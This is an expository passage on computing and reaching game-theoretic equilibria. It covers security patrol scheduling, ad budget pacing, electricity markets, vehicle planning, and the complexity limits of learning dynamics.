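If the patrol is at the main terminal with probability p, attacking there earns the attacker 6(1 − p) − 2p = 6 − 8p. Attacking the small terminal earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. The police solve one linear program for each target, which finds the best p that makes the attacker choose that target:

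- **Main terminal:** maximise −8(1 − p) subject to 6 − 8p ≥ 4p − 2, which means p ≤ 2/3. The best choice is p = 2/3, and the police expect −2.67.
- **Small terminal:** maximise −3p subject to p ≥ 2/3. The best choice is again p = 2/3, and the police expect −2.

The police prefer −2, but that value assumes that the attacker picks the small terminal, and at p = 2/3 he is indifferent between the two. Patrolling the main terminal 68% of the time makes him prefer the small one, which then earns him 0.72 against 0.56 at the main terminal, and the police expect −2.04. If both sides chose at the same moment, the Nash equilibrium would still have p = 2/3, but the police would expect only −2.18, because the attacker would sometimes choose the main terminal.

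The method solves one linear program for each attacker action, so it runs in polynomial time. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows how to merge these programs into one, whose solution gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

Ten patrols can be assigned to 100 targets in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, far too many for a linear program with one variable per assignment. But the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a patrol, so the program needs just 100 coverage probabilities, one per target. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) credits tractable features of this kind with making large deployed systems possible. When patrols must follow schedules, as air marshals do on connecting flights, some combinations of coverage probabilities are impossible, and solvers add schedules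 to the program as they need them.

The other difficulty is uncertainty about who the attacker is. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when there are several possible attacker types. The defender must choose one patrol strategy for all the types, and each type picks its own target. With eight targets and ten types, there are about a billion combinations of targets, each with its own linear program.

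Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, presented DOBSS, an exact algorithm that solves a single mixed-integer program instead. For each type t and target b it has a variable q that is 1 if type t attacks b and 0 otherwise, and requires

0 ≤ vₜ − Uₜ(x, b) ≤ M · (1 − qₜ(b)).

Here x is the patrol strategy, Uₜ(x, b) is type t's expected payoff from attacking b, vₜ is the highest expected payoff type t can get, and M is a large constant. Setting q to 1 forces b to be a best response, much as in the mixed-integer program for Nash equilibria. The example needs 80 such variables, so the solver avoids listing the billion combinations.

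### Security systems in use

DOBSS was the core of ARMOR, which began scheduling checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and patrols in its terminals in 2007. Later related systems include IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

Attacks are so rare that it is hard to tell whether these systems prevent any. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the airport police recorded a significant increase in firearm and drug seizures after ARMOR's deployment and used the system for ten years. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the algorithm's effect from other changes in policing, and seizures are only an indirect measure of protection against terrorism.

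*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) discusses TRUSTS, a system for patrolling public transport, the only one truly evaluated in the field. Researchers could run controlled experiments because the adversaries were fare evaders rather than terrorists. Patrols did better when the model allowed for adversaries who do not always choose their best response, which counts against the linear programs' assumption that they do.

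*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) also notes legitimate doubts about whether the Stackelberg model always fits, and an attacker who never watches the patrols is not responding to a commitment. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) finds a problem with how the model treats ties between targets. In the two-terminal example, the defender could break the tie and steer the attacker by moving p from 2/3 to 0.68. When patrols are restricted in where they can go, such a small adjustment may be impossible, and the usual solution then overstates the payoff the defender can count on.

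### Pacing an advertising budget

When someone opens a web page, advertisers compete in an auction to show them an ad. An advertiser usually tells the platform its budget and what a click is worth, and the platform's software bids on its behalf. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding its true value is optimal for an advertiser with no budget limit, but one with a limited budget may run out of money this way before the best opportunities arrive.

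The usual remedy is pacing, which multiplies all of an advertiser's bids by the same number α between 0 and 1. The advertiser then wins an item of value v at price p when αv > p, or v/p > 1/α, so it buys the items with the most value per dollar. No other bidding strategy does better against fixed competing bids. In a pacing equilibrium, no advertiser exceeds its budget, and each one either spends its whole budget or bids its full value.

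There can be several equilibria that differ greatly. In an example from *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017), advertisers A and B have $1 each and C has $100. The table gives their values in dollars.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| **B** | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In one equilibrium, A and C bid in full and B uses α = 0.01. A wins items 1 and 3 for $0.01 and $0.99, B wins item 2 for $1, and C pays $100 for item 4 because A also bids $100. The platform earns $102. In another equilibrium, A uses α = 0.01 and B bids in full, so C pays $1 and the platform earns $3. Finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue is NP-hard.

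Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* that even finding one equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Their proof uses items that one advertiser always wins by a wide margin. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, which is proportional to the runner-up's multiplier, so one advertiser's multiplier determines how much another spends on these items. These payments can encode the expected payoffs of a two-player game.

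Pacing equilibria are hard to compute even approximately. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) proves that finding a γ-approximate pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant γ below 1. In such an equilibrium, an advertiser must bid in full only when spending is below a fraction 1 − γ of the budget, so with γ = 0.9, someone who spends just over a tenth of their budget may still hold their bids down. At γ = 1 the problem is trivial because everyone can bid zero. The same hardness result holds for throttling, in which advertisers leave their bids unchanged but enter only a random subset of auctions. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) shows that computing an exact throttling equilibrium is as hard as computing an exact Nash equilibrium with three players.

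A mixed-integer program can find pacing equilibria of very small markets, but a real market may hold tens of billions of auctions a day. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* reports tests on real auction data with ten advertisers, in which similar auctions were grouped into items. The program solved 43 of 50 markets within five minutes when there were eight items, but only 15 of 50 when there were fifteen.

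### The rule that platforms run

Platforms adjust the multipliers as the auctions happen. A typical rule, which Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur studied, has a target spend per auction ρ and a step size ε. After an auction that cost the advertiser s, it sets

1/α ← max(1, 1/α − ε(ρ − s)).

With α = 0.5, ρ = $1 and ε = 0.1, a payment of $3 raises 1/α from 2 to 2.2, so α drops to about 0.45. An auction in which the bidder pays nothing lowers 1/α to 1.9, so α rises to about 0.53. The bidder can apply this rule without information about competitors.

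Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, give conditions under which rules of this kind converge to a unique equilibrium. Suppose an advertiser's competitors all raise their bids. The advertiser pays more for the items they still win, but no longer pays for the items they lose. The rules converge if the part of the price increase that these losses don't offset accounts for less than half of the advertiser's spending. In a model with very many auctions, this condition holds if each type of item has enough competitors with similar bids.

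The condition fails when an advertiser keeps winning by a wide margin and pays a price set by much weaker competitors, as happens with the items in the hardness proof. This plausibly explains why pacing works in busy markets. It also suggests that bids are more likely to fluctuate for an advertiser in a niche with little competition.

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, proved that an advertiser whose multiplier varies a lot must have high regret. They also simulated three advertisers under two common families of rules. The multipliers cycled, and every advertiser's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. Unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that all advertisers have low regret and stay within their constraints, even if the platform coordinates the bids.

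Jason Gaitonde and others proved in 2022 that if all advertisers use gradient-based pacing, the market achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, whether or not the pacing multipliers converge. Liquid welfare is the total value advertisers receive, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget.

*Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* reports that the adaptive rule had lower regret when it started from the equilibrium multipliers of a small, simplified version of the market than when it started from any of the fixed values tested. When advertisers have both a budget and a minimum return on spending, running separate controllers for the two can be unstable, according to simulations in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023).

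Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* that industrial auto-bidding systems mostly optimise each advertiser separately and ignore how the bids affect each other. The wide use of these systems is evidence that they control spending well enough to sell, but not that the markets they bid in are near an equilibrium.

### Changing the auction

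If winners pay their own bids, the problem becomes easy. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) shows that the equilibria are exactly the solutions of a convex program, a type of optimisation problem without misleading local optima. With vᵢⱼ for advertiser j's value for item i and Bⱼ for the budget, one form of the program is to choose multipliers β between 0 and 1 that minimise

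Σᵢ maxⱼ βⱼvᵢⱼ − Σⱼ Bⱼ log βⱼ.

The first sum is the platform's revenue. If βⱼ rises by 1%, revenue increases by about 1% of what advertiser j spends, while the second part of the formula falls by about 1% of j's budget. These changes cancel at the minimum, so j spends its whole budget unless βⱼ has reached 1. An advertiser with no competitors and a $30 budget for items worth $100 ends up with β = 0.3. The equilibrium multipliers are unique.

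Xie, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing*, solved a program of this type on a day of resampled traffic from LinkedIn's feed, where each request has several advertising slots. The winners change abruptly when two bids cross, which made simple methods oscillate. They therefore let the probability of winning change smoothly with the bid, and made this change sharper during the computation. The solver met its stopping rule after 174 iterations, which took about 61 seconds on four GPUs. At that point, every campaign that had a budget and was not at its bid cap was spending within 1% of its budget. The budget-weighted root-mean-square error in the multipliers was at most about 2%.

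The result is a benchmark for what each campaign's clicks should cost, and LinkedIn does not have to run the simulated auction in practice. Xie and colleagues chose the first-price model because it is tractable, and they have not yet tested whether the benchmark improves bidding.

According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, the major advertising exchanges, including Google's, have also changed the real auction format, moving to first-price since 2019. Google's stated reason was to make buying simpler for advertisers, not to make equilibria easier to compute. LinkedIn and X still use second-price auctions with pacing.

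A first-price pacing equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium, because an advertiser who wins an item by a wide margin could bid less and still win. It describes a market in which everyone takes prices as given, so it suits a platform that controls the bidding more than it suits advertisers who write their own bidding software.

The convex program also relies on an advertiser's value rising in proportion to what it wins. Under this assumption, equilibria are easy to compute in a Fisher market, where buyers spend fixed budgets on goods. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that if additional units of a good can be worth less than earlier ones, computing prices at which supply and demand match to within 9% is PPAD-complete.

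### Electricity markets

In models of electricity markets, the players are generating companies. Each company chooses how much to produce, and its payoff is its profit. Economists use the equilibria to estimate how far companies can push up prices, for example after a merger.

Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus total output. Company 1 produces at $10 a unit but can make only 30 units, while company 2 produces at $40 with capacity to spare. One more unit of output earns company i the price minus qᵢ, because it lowers the price of the qᵢ units already sold by a dollar each. Let λᵢ be the profit that company i would gain from one more unit of capacity Kᵢ. The equilibrium conditions come in pairs:

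- qᵢ ≥ 0 and cᵢ + λᵢ − (price − qᵢ) ≥ 0
- λᵢ ≥ 0 and Kᵢ − qᵢ ≥ 0

In each pair, at least one of the two must hold with equality. For example, if the company has spare capacity, extra capacity is worth nothing to it. This is a complementarity problem, and its solution here is q₁ = 30, q₂ = 15, a price of $55 and λ₁ = 15. Lemke–Howson solves a problem of the same form, since every action in a Nash equilibrium is either unused or a best response.

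Each pair has two possibilities, so four pairs allow 16 combinations and a thousand pairs allow about 10³⁰¹. General solvers such as PATH avoid trying them all by repeatedly replacing curved conditions with straight-line approximations and solving the resulting linear problem by pivoting. This works well on models like the one above, which has a single solution, and can handle thousands of pairs.

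Transmission limits can make equilibria much harder to compute when companies anticipate how their output affects the grid. Suppose two towns each have a power station with no fuel costs, the price in each town is 100 minus the power sold there, and the line between them can carry 3 units. If the line had unlimited capacity, each station would produce 66.7 units at a price of $33.3 and earn about $2,222. With the 3-unit limit, if one station produces 66.7 units, the other does better by cutting its output to 48.5. The line then fills with imports, the local price rises to $48.5, and the station that cut its output earns about $2,352. But if both stations produce 50, either can raise its output to 56, export 3 units and earn $2,632 instead of $2,500. No pair of fixed outputs is an equilibrium, so a solver cannot find one.

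Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Steven Stoft analysed this effect in 2000. Other networks have several equilibria, and the solver's starting point determines which one it returns. The solver can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, because the conditions test only small changes in output. A careful user tries several starting points and then checks whether any company would gain from a large change in output.

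These models are mainly used to study markets, not run them, so the natural test is whether they reproduce actual prices. Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia compared simulated and actual prices in three US markets in the summer of 1999. The simulated prices were close to the actual ones only when the model included the companies' existing commitments to supply customers at fixed prices, which reduce the gain from raising the market price. Without these commitments, the simulated prices were far too high. For this purpose, modeling the companies' contracts accurately mattered more than the choice of solver.

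### Robots and vehicles

At an intersection without traffic lights, each driver wants to get across quickly without a collision. A robot car can predict the others' paths and plan around them, but this ignores how they will react to it. In a differential game, each player continuously controls a vehicle and has their own objectives, such as reducing delay, avoiding harsh braking and keeping their distance from others.

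Computing an equilibrium for every possible situation is impractical. Describing three vehicles may take 14 numbers, such as positions, speeds and headings, and a grid with ten values of each has 10¹⁴ points. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, look for an equilibrium near one set of trajectories instead:

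1. Start with a guess at how everyone will move.
2. Near these trajectories, approximate the vehicles' motion by linear equations and each player's costs by quadratic functions.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly, working backwards from the last moment.
4. Move the trajectories towards its solution, and repeat until they stop changing.

Step 3 is fast because the derivative of a quadratic function is linear. Suppose two drivers choose how much to speed up, u₁ and u₂, and driver i's cost is (uᵢ − 2)² + (u₁ + u₂)². Setting each driver's derivative to zero gives 2u₁ + u₂ = 2 and u₁ + 2u₂ = 2, so u₁ = u₂ = 2/3. A game with many time steps requires solving one such linear system per step.

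In a simulated intersection with three players and 14 state variables, the method first converged in less than 0.25 seconds. As the situation changes, a vehicle solves the game again, starting from its previous solution. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) reports that these repeated solves take under 50 milliseconds each for three-player games on one thread of a consumer laptop, which allows more than 20 new plans a second. This is fast enough for driving, but the results don't show that the method prevents accidents on real roads.

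The solution is only local, so a driver cannot gain much by braking slightly earlier but might gain by going first instead of second. As in Chicken, an intersection often has several equilibria, here one for each order of crossing, and two cars that start from different guesses may each plan to go first. Solving the game again many times a second gives them a chance to detect and correct the conflict but doesn't guarantee that they will agree in time.

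### Language models that call a solver

In all these applications, an expert first has to write down the game. In 2025 Shilong Deng, Yongzhao Wang and Rahul Savani tested whether language models could do this from a description in words. Their system first asks the model which positions a player cannot tell apart. The model then writes the game tree as code for the Gambit package and uses Gambit's error messages to correct mistakes. This method produced correct trees significantly more often than asking for the whole tree at once. Gambit can then compute the equilibria, so the language model does not need to be good at finding them. But if the tree misrepresents what each player knows, Gambit returns a correct equilibrium of the wrong game, and checking the players' regret will not reveal the mistake.

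### What the easier problems assume

The same risk applies when experts write the model. Police can use linear programs because they commit first, but this assumes that attackers observe the patrols and respond well. Coverage probabilities rely on structure that disappears when schedules are tight, and the first-price program relies on structure that disappears when additional clicks are worth less. Vehicles compute only local solutions and rely on solving the game again before a bad one does harm.

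A fast, exact answer can therefore still be wrong about the real situation. In the airport example, if an undetected attack on the main terminal is worth 8 to the attacker instead of 6, patrolling that terminal 68% of the time no longer steers him to the small one, because his expected payoff from attacking the main terminal is 1.2 instead of 0.56. The police's expected payoff is then −2.56, not the −2.04 they calculated.

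## Whether agents can reach an equilibrium by themselves

Police departments and robotics engineers use a program to tell the players what to do. Economists more often use a Nash equilibrium to predict what people will do without such instructions. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes the usual defence of such predictions as "the players will eventually get there".

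### The argument from hardness

Many computer scientists think that the hardness theorems undermine this defence. Their argument has four steps:

1. A Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour only if players who start somewhere else reach one in a reasonable time.
2. Players who adjust to each other are carrying out a computation, which a computer can simulate.
3. No fast algorithm finds an equilibrium of every game, assuming that PPAD contains hard problems.
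4. Players therefore can't reach an equilibrium quickly in every game.

Jain's remark about the PC and the market summarizes this. Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM that the result "undermines the widespread use of Nash equilibrium as the natural condition".

Step 2 is hard to dispute. If 1,000 traders reach an equilibrium after 10,000 rounds in which each does one simple calculation, a computer can find it with ten million such calculations. A million traders may compute faster than one PC, but at most about a million times faster. If the running time doubles with each extra action, that speedup lets them handle only about 20 more actions in the same time. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibrium*, a commentary on the hardness proof in Communications of the ACM, adds that the theorems cover even centrally coordinated players, whereas real players are scattered.

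Step 1 matters only when an equilibrium is used to predict what players will do. An adviser who tells every player their part of an equilibrium has to compute it once, and no player gains by being the only one to ignore the advice. An equilibrium can also serve as a benchmark, as in LinkedIn's estimates of what each campaign's clicks should cost. Both uses need a solver that is fast enough on the game at hand, but the players don't have to find the equilibrium themselves.

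The conclusion in step 4 is about all games taken together, so an equilibrium may still be easy to reach in a particular market. *The Complexity of Coordination*, an economist's reply, reports that simple agents who interact on a network reach an equilibrium within a reasonable time, and concludes that hardness does not make equilibrium less empirically relevant. But the paper simulates only one kind of interaction, so it can't show that equilibria are easy to reach in other markets.

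*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more general result for games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. Players switch to their best response but sometimes repeat their last action. If there are many players compared with the number of actions, this rule eventually reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. No simple rule does so in all of them. The fraction is measured over possible payoff tables, and real markets are not a random sample of those, so the theorem doesn't show how often real markets would reach an equilibrium.

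Agents may also settle for an approximate equilibrium. This weakens the argument only if the approximation is good enough to stop a trader from changing strategy, and it is not yet known whether a fast algorithm can always find one with a regret of, say, 0.01.

The argument therefore rules out the claim that players always reach an equilibrium quickly. An economist who predicts an equilibrium in a particular market needs a reason specific to that market, such as a potential function that rises whenever a player switches to a strategy with a higher payoff.

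### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Some obstacles remain even if every problem in PPAD turns out to be easy. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled learning rules, in which players react to everyone's actions and their own payoffs but not to other players' payoffs. Most familiar learning rules are uncoupled, including fictitious play, best-response rules and the replicator dynamic, which shifts probability towards actions that earn more than the player's average.

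One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player earns 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, every player shows heads with probability 1/2.

If player 3 instead earns 1.04 rather than 1 for showing heads against player 1's tails, player 1 must show heads about 51% of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 50%. A rule that converges in this new game must leave player 1 at 51%. But player 1 doesn't see player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave player 1 at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

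The same reasoning applies to all three players, so near the equilibrium no player corrects their own mistakes. Small disturbances die out only if the players' rates of self-correction sum to more than zero, and here every rate is zero. The equilibrium is therefore not stable in the sense that the theorem requires, and it may be unstable.

Under the theorem, no uncoupled rule can converge reliably to Nash equilibrium if it is deterministic, runs smoothly in continuous time and depends only on the current strategies. This holds even if every game the rule faces has a single equilibrium. The theorem does not exclude rules for special classes such as zero-sum or potential games, where a player's own payoffs give information about the others', or uncoupled rules that reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly called this a conservation law for coordination, which has to be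 in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

Random moves and a little memory change the result. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one:

- If everyone has just played the same actions twice in a row, and yours is a best response, play it again.
- Otherwise, pick an action at random.

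In Chicken, two drivers who follow this rule take an average of ten rounds to settle on an equilibrium and crash an average of 2.5 times before they do. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the rule takes about a million rounds, because the players have to hit the equilibrium by chance twice in a row. Remembering only one round is not enough in general. With longer memories, similar rules work for approximate mixed equilibria.

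These rules are forms of exhaustive search and rely on players trying actions that look bad. Hart and Mas-Colell note that forbidding players to choose their currently worst action is enough to prevent convergence in the three-player game above. Each player has only two actions, so they would then always choose their best response, and their choices would cycle.

### How much the players would have to tell each other

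Uncoupled rules can therefore succeed, but they may be slow. Communication complexity, the number of bits that people with separate information must exchange to solve a problem, gives a lower limit on how many rounds these rules need. Suppose two players have N actions each and know only their own payoffs. They can simulate any uncoupled rule by telling each other the action it picks for them in each round, which takes about log₂ N bits per player per round. So if finding an equilibrium requires exchanging many bits, every uncoupled rule needs many rounds.

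Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant error, players with N actions each must exchange at least Nᶜ bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, for some constant c > 0. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this bound to almost N², about as many bits as it takes to send a whole payoff table. A correlated equilibrium takes only about N log N bits, and a coarse correlated equilibrium takes some power of log N. With a thousand actions, ignoring constants, N² is a million and N log N is about 10,000.

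The proofs encode an end-of-line graph in the two payoff tables so that neither table alone shows which arrows exist. The players can learn about one node by exchanging a few bits, but finding the end of a line takes almost as many bits as there are nodes. The proofs then use a copying game like the one in Rubinstein's PPAD-ETH proof to ensure that every approximate equilibrium reveals the end of a line.

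This result rules out fast convergence under any uncoupled rule, including randomized rules with unlimited memory and computing power, and it holds without any assumption about PPAD. But for two players, slow convergence means roughly N² rounds, which is still polynomial. Two programs with a thousand actions each could exchange their payoff tables, which are about two megabytes each at two bytes per payoff.

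The limit is much more severe with many players. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that with n players and two actions each, the number of rounds needed to reach an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may play anything. Both results apply only to small errors. Two players with N actions each can reach an error of about 0.382 by exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N.

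### Equilibria that form a loop

Knowing everyone's payoffs does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, use this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria. Changing one player's action at a time leads through all of them, from Top and Left to Top and Right, Middle and Right, Middle and Centre, Bottom and Centre, Bottom and Left, and back to Top and Left. At each change, the player who switches is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six edges.

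The loop of equilibria has a hole, but the set of all strategy profiles does not. Milionis and colleagues prove that no learning rule can keep every equilibrium fixed and steadily draw all other profiles to the loop, just as you cannot pull a drumskin onto its rim without moving the rim or tearing the skin.

The theorem covers all continuous, deterministic rules that keep every equilibrium fixed, regardless of what the players know or how long they compute. It uses a strict definition of convergence, in which some measure of progress must fall at every profile that is not an equilibrium and stay constant along the loop. The theorem does not cover random rules, or rules for games without ties of this kind, where equilibria are isolated points and the players can move straight towards one of them.

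Games with such ties are rare, since a tiny random change to the payoffs usually breaks the loop. Approximate equilibria form a thick ring that survives small changes, so the obstacle remains for them. According to Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, this holds for errors up to about 0.09. The result requires a stronger assumption about the rule, namely that play can come to rest at every approximate equilibrium.

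A rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium is not a model of learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to compute a single step of a rule. Nash's map is quick to compute but can cycle forever. If a rule heads straight for an equilibrium, one step is enough to determine a line that contains it. Biggar and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find any equilibrium on a given line, so if that step were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

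They conjecture that the same holds for every rule that converges in all games, even one that needs exponentially many steps. So far they have proved the weaker result that PPAD equals the smaller class CLS if such a rule and a measure of its progress are both quick to compute. They also show that the usual style of proof, which queries the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

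Biggar and colleagues would rather predict where a natural learning rule ends up, and they propose the replicator dynamic as that rule. Under it, the driver in Chicken who starts out more likely to dare ends up always daring, and the other ends up always yielding. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can find these end states in every game.

In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues study a different target, local equilibria, in which no player's payoff rises at a positive rate as they start to change their strategy. These matter when payoffs are not concave, as when neural networks are trained against each other, because a true equilibrium may not exist. In their example, two players each pick three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are quadratic and zero-sum. The local equilibria are a six-edged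 loop and one separate point.

In such games, no continuous deterministic rule can keep every local equilibrium fixed and also make the whole set a stable target for all starting points. The theorem covers gradient play, projected gradient methods, variants that look a step ahead, momentum, and step sizes that change over time. Momentum and other forms of memory avoid this result only if they change the shape of the target, for example by filling the hole in the loop. The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules, rules that move along the loop, or rules that head for one chosen local equilibrium. It is therefore no reason to stop using gradient methods, but it does mean that nobody can prove this strong form of convergence for them in all such games.

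### When each agent solves the game separately

Designers of multi-agent systems can avoid many of these obstacles by giving the agents the payoffs and a solver, but they must still make sure that the agents choose the same equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers can both dare if their programs choose different equilibria. If ten agents each pick at random between two equilibria, they all agree only one time in 512.

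Agents can choose the same equilibrium by sharing a solver with a fixed selection rule. Each agent runs the same deterministic program on the same input, including the same action order, tolerance and any random seed. With Lemke–Howson, they must also drop the same label. The agents don't need to exchange messages during play, but each must know everyone's payoffs.

Self-interested owners may misreport those payoffs. Suppose Row claims that a crash is worth 3 to her instead of 0. Daring then appears to be her best action whatever Column does, so the only equilibrium of the reported game has Row daring and Column yielding, and she gets 7. If Column makes the same claim, the solver's solution is for both to dare.

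Agents can select an equilibrium by accepting whichever one the program returns. This adds nothing to the running time, but the choice is arbitrary, and in Chicken it may depend on which driver is listed first in the input. A rule that treats the drivers alike can only select the mixed equilibrium, in which they sometimes crash.

Principled rules for choosing among equilibria are hard to apply in the worst case. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure starts from a shared guess about everyone's behaviour and gradually replaces it with the players' actual strategies. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that computing the equilibrium this procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, as is computing the one that the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds. These results matter mainly for larger games, because in games with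 up to about ten actions per player, a program can list all the equilibria and apply any rule to them.

A mediator avoids the selection problem by telling each agent what to play. The linear program is quick to solve, and for a thousand actions each recommendation is only about ten bits long. But all agents must trust the mediator, and it needs the payoffs, a private channel to each agent and a connection that works whenever they play. A mediator is therefore more practical for a platform that already runs an auction than for cars that meet on a country road.

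For those cars, a convention such as "yield to the car on the right" is simpler. It requires no payoffs, solver or messages, only a difference between the players that both can see. But somebody has to write the rule in advance, and it fails in situations nobody foresaw, such as four cars arriving at once from four directions.

Agents can also develop conventions by adapting to each other. The 2019 paper *α-Rank* models this as evolution in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to match but prefer different ways of matching. The populations spend about half their time in each matched outcome and almost none in the mismatched ones. Evolution avoids mismatches in this game but does not consistently favor either match, so two groups that adapted separately may still fail to match when they meet. The Diplomacy programs trained only by self-play had this problem when playing with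 people.

Communication works best when one agent proposes an equilibrium and the others check it. Each agent computes their own regret and replies with a single bit. The proposal can be short because every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium with small supports. Babichenko and Rubinstein put the total communication at a power of log N bits. Finding the proposal takes much more communication when no agent knows all the payoffs, since the N² bound then applies.

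Agents with conflicting interests must also agree on who speaks first. In Chicken, if Row announces that she will dare, Column's best reply is to yield, so Row has no reason to change her plan. If both announce at the same moment that they will dare, they still haven't settled who will yield. A fixed order of speaking prevents this, but that order is itself a convention, and it gives the first speaker a payoff of 7 and the second a payoff of 2.
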